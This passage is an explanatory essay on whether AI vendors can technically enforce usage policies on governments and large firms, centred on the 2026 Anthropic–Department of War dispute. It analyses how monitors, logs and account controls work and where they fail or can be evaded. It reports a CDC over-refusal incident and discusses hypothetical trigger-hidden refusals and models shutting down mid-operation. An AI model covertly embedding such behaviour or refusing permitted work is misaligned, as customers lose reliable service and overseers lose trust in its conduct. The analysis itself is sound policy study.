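# Can AI vendors enforce use limits on powerful customers by technical means?

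## How an AI vendor can see and stop what a customer does

Companies that sell access to their large AI models require customers to accept, by contract, a list of forbidden uses called a usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who sends a prompt to its Claude models, directly or through a reseller. It forbids uses including malware, election disinformation, weapons design, predictive policing and tracking people's communications without their consent. AI vendors' customers now include armies, intelligence services and very large banks. A vendor might enforce its policy on them by technical means, monitoring what they do and blocking some of it, or it might have only their signed promise to rely on.

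The list of banned uses is not the same for every customer, because Anthropic reserves the right to write different terms for governments. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of allowing carefully selected agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping the bans on weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance. What counts as a breach therefore depends on the customer's contract, and a monitor built for the general policy would apply the wrong rules to some government customers.

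Here, a customer counts as powerful if it can replace the vendor, punish it or change the laws that govern it. A state can do all three. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government, recounts a February 2026 meeting where Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that there were "many other vendors to choose from". Hegseth also threatened to bar Anthropic from government work as a national security risk, or to compel it by law to supply its models without restrictions. A bank can't do either of those things, but it can switch vendors, and if a hundred large firms want the same change in a product, they will probably get it.

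### Three layers and an account

In the same ruling, the court described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. The first is training before release, in which Anthropic shapes the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which includes declining some requests. The second is runtime monitoring, which automatically checks prompts and outputs and can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and, in some instances, intervene. The third is the usage policy, which the customer promises to follow.

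Training, monitoring and contracts have different weak points. The effects of training go wherever the model goes, because they are stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. But the model can assess a request only from the contents of the conversation. Whoever controls the computers that run the monitoring controls what it records and who reads the record. A contract applies even where the vendor can't see what the customer does, but the vendor can enforce it only after a breach, and only if it learns of the breach and is willing to act.

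Beyond these layers, Anthropic can act on the account itself by warning the customer, slowing its traffic, or suspending or ending its access. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of the number appealed. With a total that large, most of the banned accounts must belong to individuals and small customers, for whom a ban is final unless an appeal succeeds.

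Identity checks help vendors stop banned users from returning under another name. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask a person for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number as well. Verification can also loosen the controls. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards, so that blocks meant for unknown users don't interrupt their legitimate work. Identity checks do little to constrain a ministry of defence, because the vendor already knows who it is and the ministry would not return under a false name.

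### What enforcement needs

For a vendor to enforce a use limit by technical means, four things have to hold:

1. The vendor must see the use, or have a machine in place that does.
2. It must judge the use correctly, telling a breach from permitted work that looks similar.
3. It must be able to stop the use, by blocking a reply, closing an account or disabling the product.
4. It must withstand the customer's reaction, which may be a lawsuit, a lost contract, a move to a competitor or a new law.

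If any of them fails, the vendor must rely on the contract. The first and third depend mainly on how the model reaches the customer. The second depends partly on statistics and partly on facts the vendor lacks. The fourth has little to do with technology, but it still shapes it, as the history of data retention in 2026 shows.

### How delivery decides what the vendor can see and stop

A vendor can supply a model in roughly five ways. The first three are hosted services, in which the model runs on the vendor's or a cloud company's machines and the customer reaches it over a network.

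| Delivery | Trained behaviour | Runtime monitoring | Who can cut off access | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own service | Works | Works, on single requests and across them | The vendor | The vendor |
| Cloud company's platform | Works | Works, with review by the cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Hosted service without data retention | Works | Works on single requests | The vendor or the cloud company | Nobody, apart from narrow exceptions |
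| Isolated deployment | Works | At most a monitor that the vendor cannot read | The customer or its contractor | The customer |
| Weights handed over | Works until someone retrains the model | Only what the customer installs | Nobody outside | The customer, if it keeps any |

A vendor can monitor customers most closely when they use its own service. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not by default store developers' conversations with most of its models, but it stores those with its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families, for 30 days. If its automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the content for up to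 two years.

Keeping data for 30 days matters because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be detected only when a classifier examines many requests together. A vendor that deletes each exchange after answering can still block a bad request, but it can't detect patterns across requests.

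When the customer buys the same model through a cloud company, that company usually keeps the logs instead of the model's developer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells models from many developers on its Bedrock platform. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what classifiers flag, and does not share the content with Anthropic. Amazon also holds the power to suspend the customer. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models it hosts. OpenAI has no access to the prompts or outputs, authorised Microsoft employees may read flagged samples, and Microsoft can throttle or suspend the account.

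The company that wrote the usage policy often isn't the one that can see violations of it. Amazon looks for violations of other developers' policies as well as its own, but Anthropic depends on Amazon's diligence and willingness to confront what may be one of its biggest cloud customers. Some cloud routes, such as Claude Platform on AWS, are exceptions because they leave Anthropic in charge of the data.

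Controls can be even looser in government clouds. In mid-2025 Microsoft told users of its US government cloud that some abuse-monitoring features were off there and that the customer was responsible for detecting and limiting misuse. Content filters stayed on by default, but agencies could apply to have them modified.

Under zero data retention, an option for business customers, the vendor does not store prompts or responses once the model has answered. This weakens monitoring without ending it. Classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the usage policy and the company's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. But the vendor cannot look for patterns across past requests or have a person review them later. OpenAI makes customers with this option responsible for their own users' compliance. It reserves the right to withdraw the option for particular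 models if it needs to investigate severe risks, but promises the affected customer written notice first. That notice is fair to an innocent customer, though it also gives a guilty one time to hide its misuse.

An isolated deployment is a copy of the model on a network that the vendor cannot reach, such as a classified one. Training is almost the only technical control the vendor has over it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Department of War's prompts, and that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic can train a new model to behave differently, but it has to replace the old model entirely, and only after cloud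 providers and the department have tested and approved it. The court called the usage policy for this work a purely contractual limit.

Handing over the weights gives up more control, because the customer can then alter the model itself. Further training can wear away the refusals the vendor built in, without the vendor knowing. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models for anyone to download. On Bedrock, Amazon retains flagged traffic on OpenAI's other models but exempts these. The exemption is unsurprising, since a customer who disliked being monitored could run the same model on its own machines. The vendor still has a licence and some chance of learning about breaches from the press.

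### A worked example of judging

Suppose the vendor does see the traffic. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor used to detect something rare.

A vendor handles 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 break the policy. Its monitor catches 95% of the bad prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- True alarms: 95% of 100, which is 95.
- Missed violations: 5.
- False alarms: 0.1% of 999,900, which is about 1,000.

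The monitor therefore raises about 1,095 alarms a day, and fewer than one in eleven is real. It is a good monitor by most standards, but permitted prompts outnumber violations by almost ten thousand to one, so even its low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Catching every violation would add only five true alarms a day. To make even half the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in ten thousand, roughly a tenth of what it was.

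The effects of false alarms depend on how the vendor responds to an alarm. If the monitor blocks the reply, about a thousand legitimate requests fail each day. If a person spends five minutes reading each flagged exchange, the reviews take about 91 hours a day, which requires eleven to twelve full-time reviewers. They will spend most of that time reading the private business of customers who did nothing wrong. If an alarm automatically suspends the account, the vendor will eventually cut off a customer such as a hospital.

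A real figure suggests the same conclusion, though it isn't directly comparable. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger in under 5% of sessions. The safeguards cover cyber, biology and chemistry queries, and when they trigger, the system can pass the query to an older model, Opus 4.8. The figure combines correct and false alarms, and it counts sessions, whereas the example counts prompts. It also doesn't show what share of misuse the safeguards detect. Still, if the true rate is close to 5% and serious misuse is as rare as one would hope, most of the affected sessions are legitimate. It would then make sense that Anthropic chose a mild response and that its usage policy says a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

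Reversed bans are another rough indicator of how often enforcement goes wrong. By its own later judgement, Anthropic made at least 42,000 mistaken bans in six months, about 0.4% of all bans. The real error rate could be much higher, since most banned users never appealed. Human review helps with such mistakes. Customers who have obtained an exemption from that review are often large and sensitive ones, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for exempt customers.

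Powerful customers also trigger false alarms. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The general-purpose product did not take the agency's mission and expertise into account. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model's use to the agency's work. The government later cited the incident against the company in court.

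The arithmetic changes when the customer itself has decided to break the policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency sends all of the million prompts and that 100,000 of them serve a banned programme. The same monitor would now raise 95,000 true alarms and 900 false ones. The whole difficulty in the first case was that violations were rare, and here they are not. An army or a ministry that routinely breaks the policy should therefore be easy to catch, provided the monitor can recognise a violation.

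### Prompts that cannot be judged from the text

An AI vendor often cannot tell from the text it sees whether a customer is breaking its rules. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids tracking people by monitoring their communications without their consent, and this includes analysing material collected earlier. It permits analysis that the individuals have agreed to, for example to detect fraud on a bank account. A bank that recorded its customers' calls with their agreement could therefore send the prompt "summarise these call transcripts", while a security service that tapped the same calls would be forbidden to, even though the prompt and transcripts could be identical.

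Whether a customer may use a model to summarize recorded conversations depends on who the speakers are, whether they agreed, how the customer got the recordings and what it will do with the summaries. Only the customer knows these facts. A better classifier doesn't solve this, because if a permitted use and a prohibited one give it the same input, it must give the same answer to both and will be wrong about one. A trained model deciding whether to refuse has the same problem.

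A vendor can get slightly better at telling permitted use from prohibited use by finding out who the customer is, since transcripts from a security service are more suspicious than transcripts from a call centre. It can also look at the volume of use, if it keeps logs, or ask the customer about the use and decide whether to believe the answer. Terms tailored to government customers make the judgement harder. For example, the Department of War's terms with Anthropic allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. Under such terms, whether a prompt about intercepted calls is allowed depends on the callers' nationality and on how many other people are being monitored. The vendor can't learn either from a customer who sends one transcript at a time with the names removed.

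Requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon are easier to detect than surveillance or targeting, because more of the evidence is in the text. This is probably why vendors have built most of their real-time blocking for those fields. The uses that a vendor is most likely to dispute with a state, such as surveillance and targeting, involve requests that look like summarising, translating, sorting and matching. Even in the fields where monitoring works best, determined users can sometimes defeat it.

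### Customers who can change the monitoring

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using its strongest models, even for businesses that already had zero-retention agreements. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers also had to opt into a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff could review them. With every earlier model on the platform, that data had stayed inside Amazon's boundary. For a short time, the policy let Anthropic see how customers used its strongest models on Bedrock, which it had not been able to do before.

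Customers objected, many for good reasons. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see client material, privileged documents or safety reports, and letting another company hold their data means new contracts and audits. OpenAI, a competitor, saw a chance to attract these customers. In August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the content. Axios contrasted the two companies' approaches in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

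Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a change of course, worked out with more than 100 customers in talks that included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemic. Customers can now keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic, but the flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. In the meantime, eligible customers got zero data retention on the strongest models, on Bedrock until the end of 2026. AWS's *Data retention* now labels the old sharing setting as legacy, and Amazon no longer passes content to model developers.

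This may be a good trade for most of the threats Anthropic had in mind, such as stolen credentials, cyberattacks and attempts to develop biological weapons. A bank wants to catch a thief who is using its account at least as much as Anthropic does. But the arrangement depends on the customer and the vendor wanting the same thing. If the customer's own leadership ordered the forbidden use, an alert sent to the customer goes to the people responsible for it.

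OpenAI's design lets the vendor see somewhat more. The company receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. It receives the content, even flagged content, only if the customer chooses to share it. If a large customer set off a severe alert and said the work was legitimate, OpenAI might therefore have no text to check that claim against.

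## Anthropic and the US Department of War

In early 2026 the leaders of the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, rejected Anthropic's use limits outright. The department said it feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no way to do so, which meant that it also had no way to enforce its own policy. Two federal courts ruled on the department's response within a month of each other and reached opposite results.

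### Two limits and a new clause

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department had worked under those two limits from the start and had shown no sign of thinking them dangerous. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

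The dispute began in the fall of 2025, over plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a customer use a product for any legal purpose, even one the vendor's policy forbids. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum, with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", that instructed officials to put the clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

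A usage policy lets the vendor object to a lawful programme. The clause removes that ability, though it doesn't permit anything illegal.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address. US agencies have bought records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and a model can combine far more of those records than any team of analysts could read. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. Reliability is the easier argument for a supplier to make, since manufacturers routinely warn customers against uses a product can't handle. With the surveillance argument, the supplier is asking the customer to accept its opinion of where the law falls short, which a defence ministry was always likely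 to resent.

Fox News reported in February that a Pentagon spokesman had denied that the department wanted either use. If the denial was sincere, the limits would have restricted the department little in practice, but it could still object to needing a supplier's permission. Hegseth's explanation suggests this was its objection. He told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

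### The deadline and the two designations

Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Amodei traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wished. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut Anthropic off from the department, the department's contractors and other agencies, and designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill orders for national defence.

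Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the department. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

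Michael wrote a four-page justification afterwards, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered all its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

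Hegseth had used two laws. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on administrative law, describes § 4713 as a rarely used power, which the department chose over the ordinary ways of ending a contract. Challenges to the two kinds of designation go to different courts, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case in San Francisco and another in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

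The legal reach of a designation is much narrower than Hegseth's post suggested. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from a law firm that advises contractors, reports that the Justice Department told the San Francisco court that defence contractors could keep using Claude under § 3252 for commercial work and for other agencies. They could also use it, under a general licence, to write software for one of the Department of War's national security systems. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order every contractor to boycott Anthropic.

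More than a hundred business customers still contacted Anthropic after the post, worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A state can evidently do a lot of damage to a vendor before the legal meaning of its order is clear.

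### What Anthropic could see and change

Anthropic could not see or stop what the department did with Claude Gov after delivering it. If the department had used Claude to search the communications of a million Americans, the company could have learned of it only from a leak, a contractor or the press.

The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, the day after the deadline, illustrates this lack of visibility. The US military chose targets with the help of Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, according to Newsweek. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...").

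Even with full visibility, Anthropic might not have had grounds to object. Its policy forbade lethal *autonomous* warfare, and a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve falls outside that ban if the officer really decides. To tell real approval from a formality, a vendor would need to know how long the officer looked at each target and what else the officer consulted, and prompts don't contain that information.

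Training was the only technical control Anthropic had left, and the department had some control over that too. Cloud companies and the department test each new version of the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The department decides whether to use the new version, and keeps using the old one until it decides.

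### The government's fear of sabotage

In his memorandum Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that the model could drift as Anthropic added new data, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

In the strongest form of the worry, an army builds a model into its planning, its intelligence work and perhaps its weapons. The supplier sincerely and publicly believes that some lawful military uses are wrong. The supplier also trains every new version, and the army needs new versions because its enemies will have them. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in a new situation. If the supplier and the army disagree during a war, the model might fail when lives depend on it.

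Michael supported this with two incidents. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. He called this an "approval role" in operational decisions. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

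On March 17, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off around the time of an operation. Anthropic's evidence refuted this claim. The company submitted sworn statements that deployed models are static and that it cannot access them, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. Michael's March 24 declaration did not repeat the claim, and the government's lawyers wrote in later briefs that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

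The December telephone call is harder to judge. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco read the evidence as showing that Anthropic was offering a way around its limits and had asked for no say in operations beyond them. An emergency exception does loosen a rule, but a commander with missiles on the way would probably still regard a mandatory call to a software company as a veto. Only the contract would have enforced that veto, though, because Claude would have worked the same way whether or not anyone called. A commander could have skipped the call without endangering the mission, at the risk of a contract dispute.

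The question about the past operation seems weaker. Michael named no step that anyone at Anthropic took to stop the use, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Suppliers need to be able to ask whether their model can do a task, and a rule that treats that question as a sign of disloyalty would make military AI less safe.

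### Training as a form of control

Once the remote switch was no longer at issue, the government relied on an argument about training. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgments. Lin found no reason to expect this from Anthropic, but the government was right about the technology, since the effects of training remain in the model even on networks the vendor can't access. Kevin Frazier's *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) calls the documents that encode a model's values the highest-leverage point in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. A vendor that wanted to restrain an army by technical means would have to do it through the values it trains into the model.

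It matters a great deal whether the vendor tells the customer about a refusal it has built in. A company might train a model to refuse to choose targets without human approval and tell the customer so. The customer can then test the model and decide not to buy it, and the refusal is a known feature of the product, like a speed limiter on a truck. If the company instead hid the behaviour so that it appeared only in a real operation, most people would call that sabotage. A model may also refuse something by accident, when its makers never meant it to. This is probably why the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

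The department's tests should easily catch an open refusal, but they are less reliable at catching rare failures. Suppose testers send a new model 10,000 realistic prompts and it wrongly refuses none of them. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the armed forces then send the model 100,000 prompts a day, it could still wrongly refuse up to 30 a day. This calculation doesn't cover behaviour that someone has hidden behind a special trigger, because the testers' prompts may never contain the trigger.

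So the government was right that testing can't exclude the danger. But the same arithmetic applies to models from OpenAI, Google and everyone else, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, made a similar point about vendors' power to update their products. Vendors do have that power, but they have it over most of the hosted software the government uses, including cloud storage and collaboration tools. If that power were enough for a designation under § 3252, the secretary could designate almost any software company over an ordinary contract dispute.

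The government needed a reason to single out Anthropic in particular, and the reason it gave was a loss of trust. Joel Thayer (2026) made the best case for taking that reason seriously in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that companies may criticise the government, but he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". His argument has some merit, because a vendor that has announced which lawful uses it opposes has given its customer a reason to wonder how its next model will behave, and other vendors have not.

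Signing would not have removed this worry. The government's lawyers wrote that the department feared secret changes "regardless of" its contractual rights, and Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the clause on February 27. That makes it hard to explain why Hegseth asked for nothing else in his ultimatum, or why Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation.

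### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin provisionally blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. Under § 3252, the danger must come from an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously plant unwanted functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly. Asking awkward questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary either.

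She also found that the department had skipped the safeguards required for using the power. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they were inadequate, but the record contained only his bare statement that none were available. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead.

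Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it notice and a chance to respond. She relied heavily on timing and on the officials' words. Hegseth announced the decision on February 27, and Michael wrote the reasons for it one business day later. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memorandum, Michael counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it.

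She also pointed to the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The government could answer that a defence ministry should worry about relying on an unreliable supplier for an indispensable product. But forcing Anthropic to keep supplying models would be a strange response to suspected sabotage, because Anthropic would still be training them. The government's later conduct is also hard to square with a fear of sabotage. By April the White House was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was already deploying it, according to news reports.

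Anthropic lost its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. More importantly for vendors, Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. She protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits without punishment, but did not require a customer that would rather go elsewhere to obey them.

Under her reasoning, Anthropic succeeded largely because it proved that it had no access to deployed models. A vendor that could monitor a military customer and switch off the customer's model could not have offered that proof, and Michael's memorandum would have described that vendor's product fairly accurately.

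### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the beginning. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Dep't of War*. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

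At the May 19 hearing, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision and saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part. On June 3 the department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court joined the two petitions.

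On September 25 it denied them both by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. They read § 4713 to mean that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought the designation was reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

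The argument had changed since March, when Michael imagined someone at Anthropic interfering during a battle. In Katsas's scenario, the model stops without anyone interfering, because of how Anthropic trained it months earlier, perhaps with good intentions. Proof that Anthropic has no back door and is acting in good faith doesn't address this risk. The department's own testing is the best answer, since it makes such failures less likely, but it can't rule them out.

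Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's widely used summary of the case, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not" by mistake. Her remarks in May suggest that she, like Lin, would not uphold the label without some sign of malice.

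### Why the two courts disagreed

The two definitions look alike at first and differ where it counted.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
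| Retaliation for speech | Found | Rejected |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

An adversary is an enemy, and to subvert a system is to turn it against its owner, so only a strained reading of those words would cover a company in open contract talks. The other statute is broader, because "any person" includes Anthropic and people often manipulate things for harmless reasons. The government itself pressed this difference after Lin's ruling, when it told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Each court could therefore be right about the statute before it.

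The majority's reading of "manipulate" is still open to argument. In § 4713 the word ends a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Lawyers often interpret a general item at the end of a list by the specific items before it, which would limit "manipulate" to hostile acts. But the list also includes extracting data, which a company can do without malice, and Congress wrote "maliciously" before the item on unwanted functions but not before "manipulate". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) objected that the majority took key parts of its reading from a dictionary, even though Congress's own discussions of the law describe a different kind of threat.

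If the majority's reading holds, it probably applies well beyond Anthropic. Every AI company trains its models to decline some requests, and a refusal denies the customer use of the product, at least for that request. A more effective built-in limit would fit the definition better. Because the government would not have to show malice, a vendor's main protection would be the secretary's own judgement of what is risky.

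Both courts applied the same First Amendment, so wording doesn't explain their disagreement over free speech. The judges drew different conclusions from largely the same events. Anthropic refused a contract term and also criticised the government in public, and the punishment came after both. Lin thought the criticism had prompted it, because Anthropic had held to its refusal for months while the private talks stayed friendly. The majority accepted the refusal itself as a sufficient reason. Besides the designation, Lin was reviewing a ban across the whole government and a boycott with no basis in law, which are easier to see as punishment than a decision about what the military buys.

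I think the dates alone suggest that Lin has the stronger argument here, because officials who feared sabotage would probably have mentioned it before the dispute reached the newspapers.

### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed panels that had sided with the executive, and he thought a rehearing likely. The court had not decided when he wrote on November 20. A different appeals court has the government's appeal against Lin's first order, and had paused it at both sides' request to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

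The technology industry has mostly taken Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists about fifteen outside briefs supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, from groups including former judges, former heads of the armed services, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one for the government, by Thayer. The trade associations had told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way without any prior findings or process.

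The § 4713 designation remains in effect for now, so contractors may not use Claude on the department's contracts. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors for their other work. The department's contracts now include the clause Hegseth wanted instead of the two limits that started the dispute, and other vendors have taken up the work.

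## OpenAI's and Google's safeguards on classified networks

OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, and said it would enforce much the same limits by technical means. If that works, a vendor can agree to let a military use its models for any lawful purpose and still block the uses it objects to. Google signed a similar agreement two months later but reportedly kept less control over its filters.

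### What OpenAI's contract forbids

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) appeared on February 28, the day after the deal. It sets out three "red lines" against using OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions like those of a "social credit" system. OpenAI relies on four safeguards on top of existing law. It delivers its models only through the cloud, runs a "safety stack" of classifiers and other controls around them, has its own security-cleared staff work with the department, and can end the contract if the department breaks it.

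The company published the main contract terms with the announcement, although Tom's Hardware reported at the time that the two sides had not yet signed a formal contract. The terms allow the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and include a weaker form of each red line.

| Red line | Contract wording published on February 28 | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Surveillance law and department directives |
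| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Law and the department's own policy |
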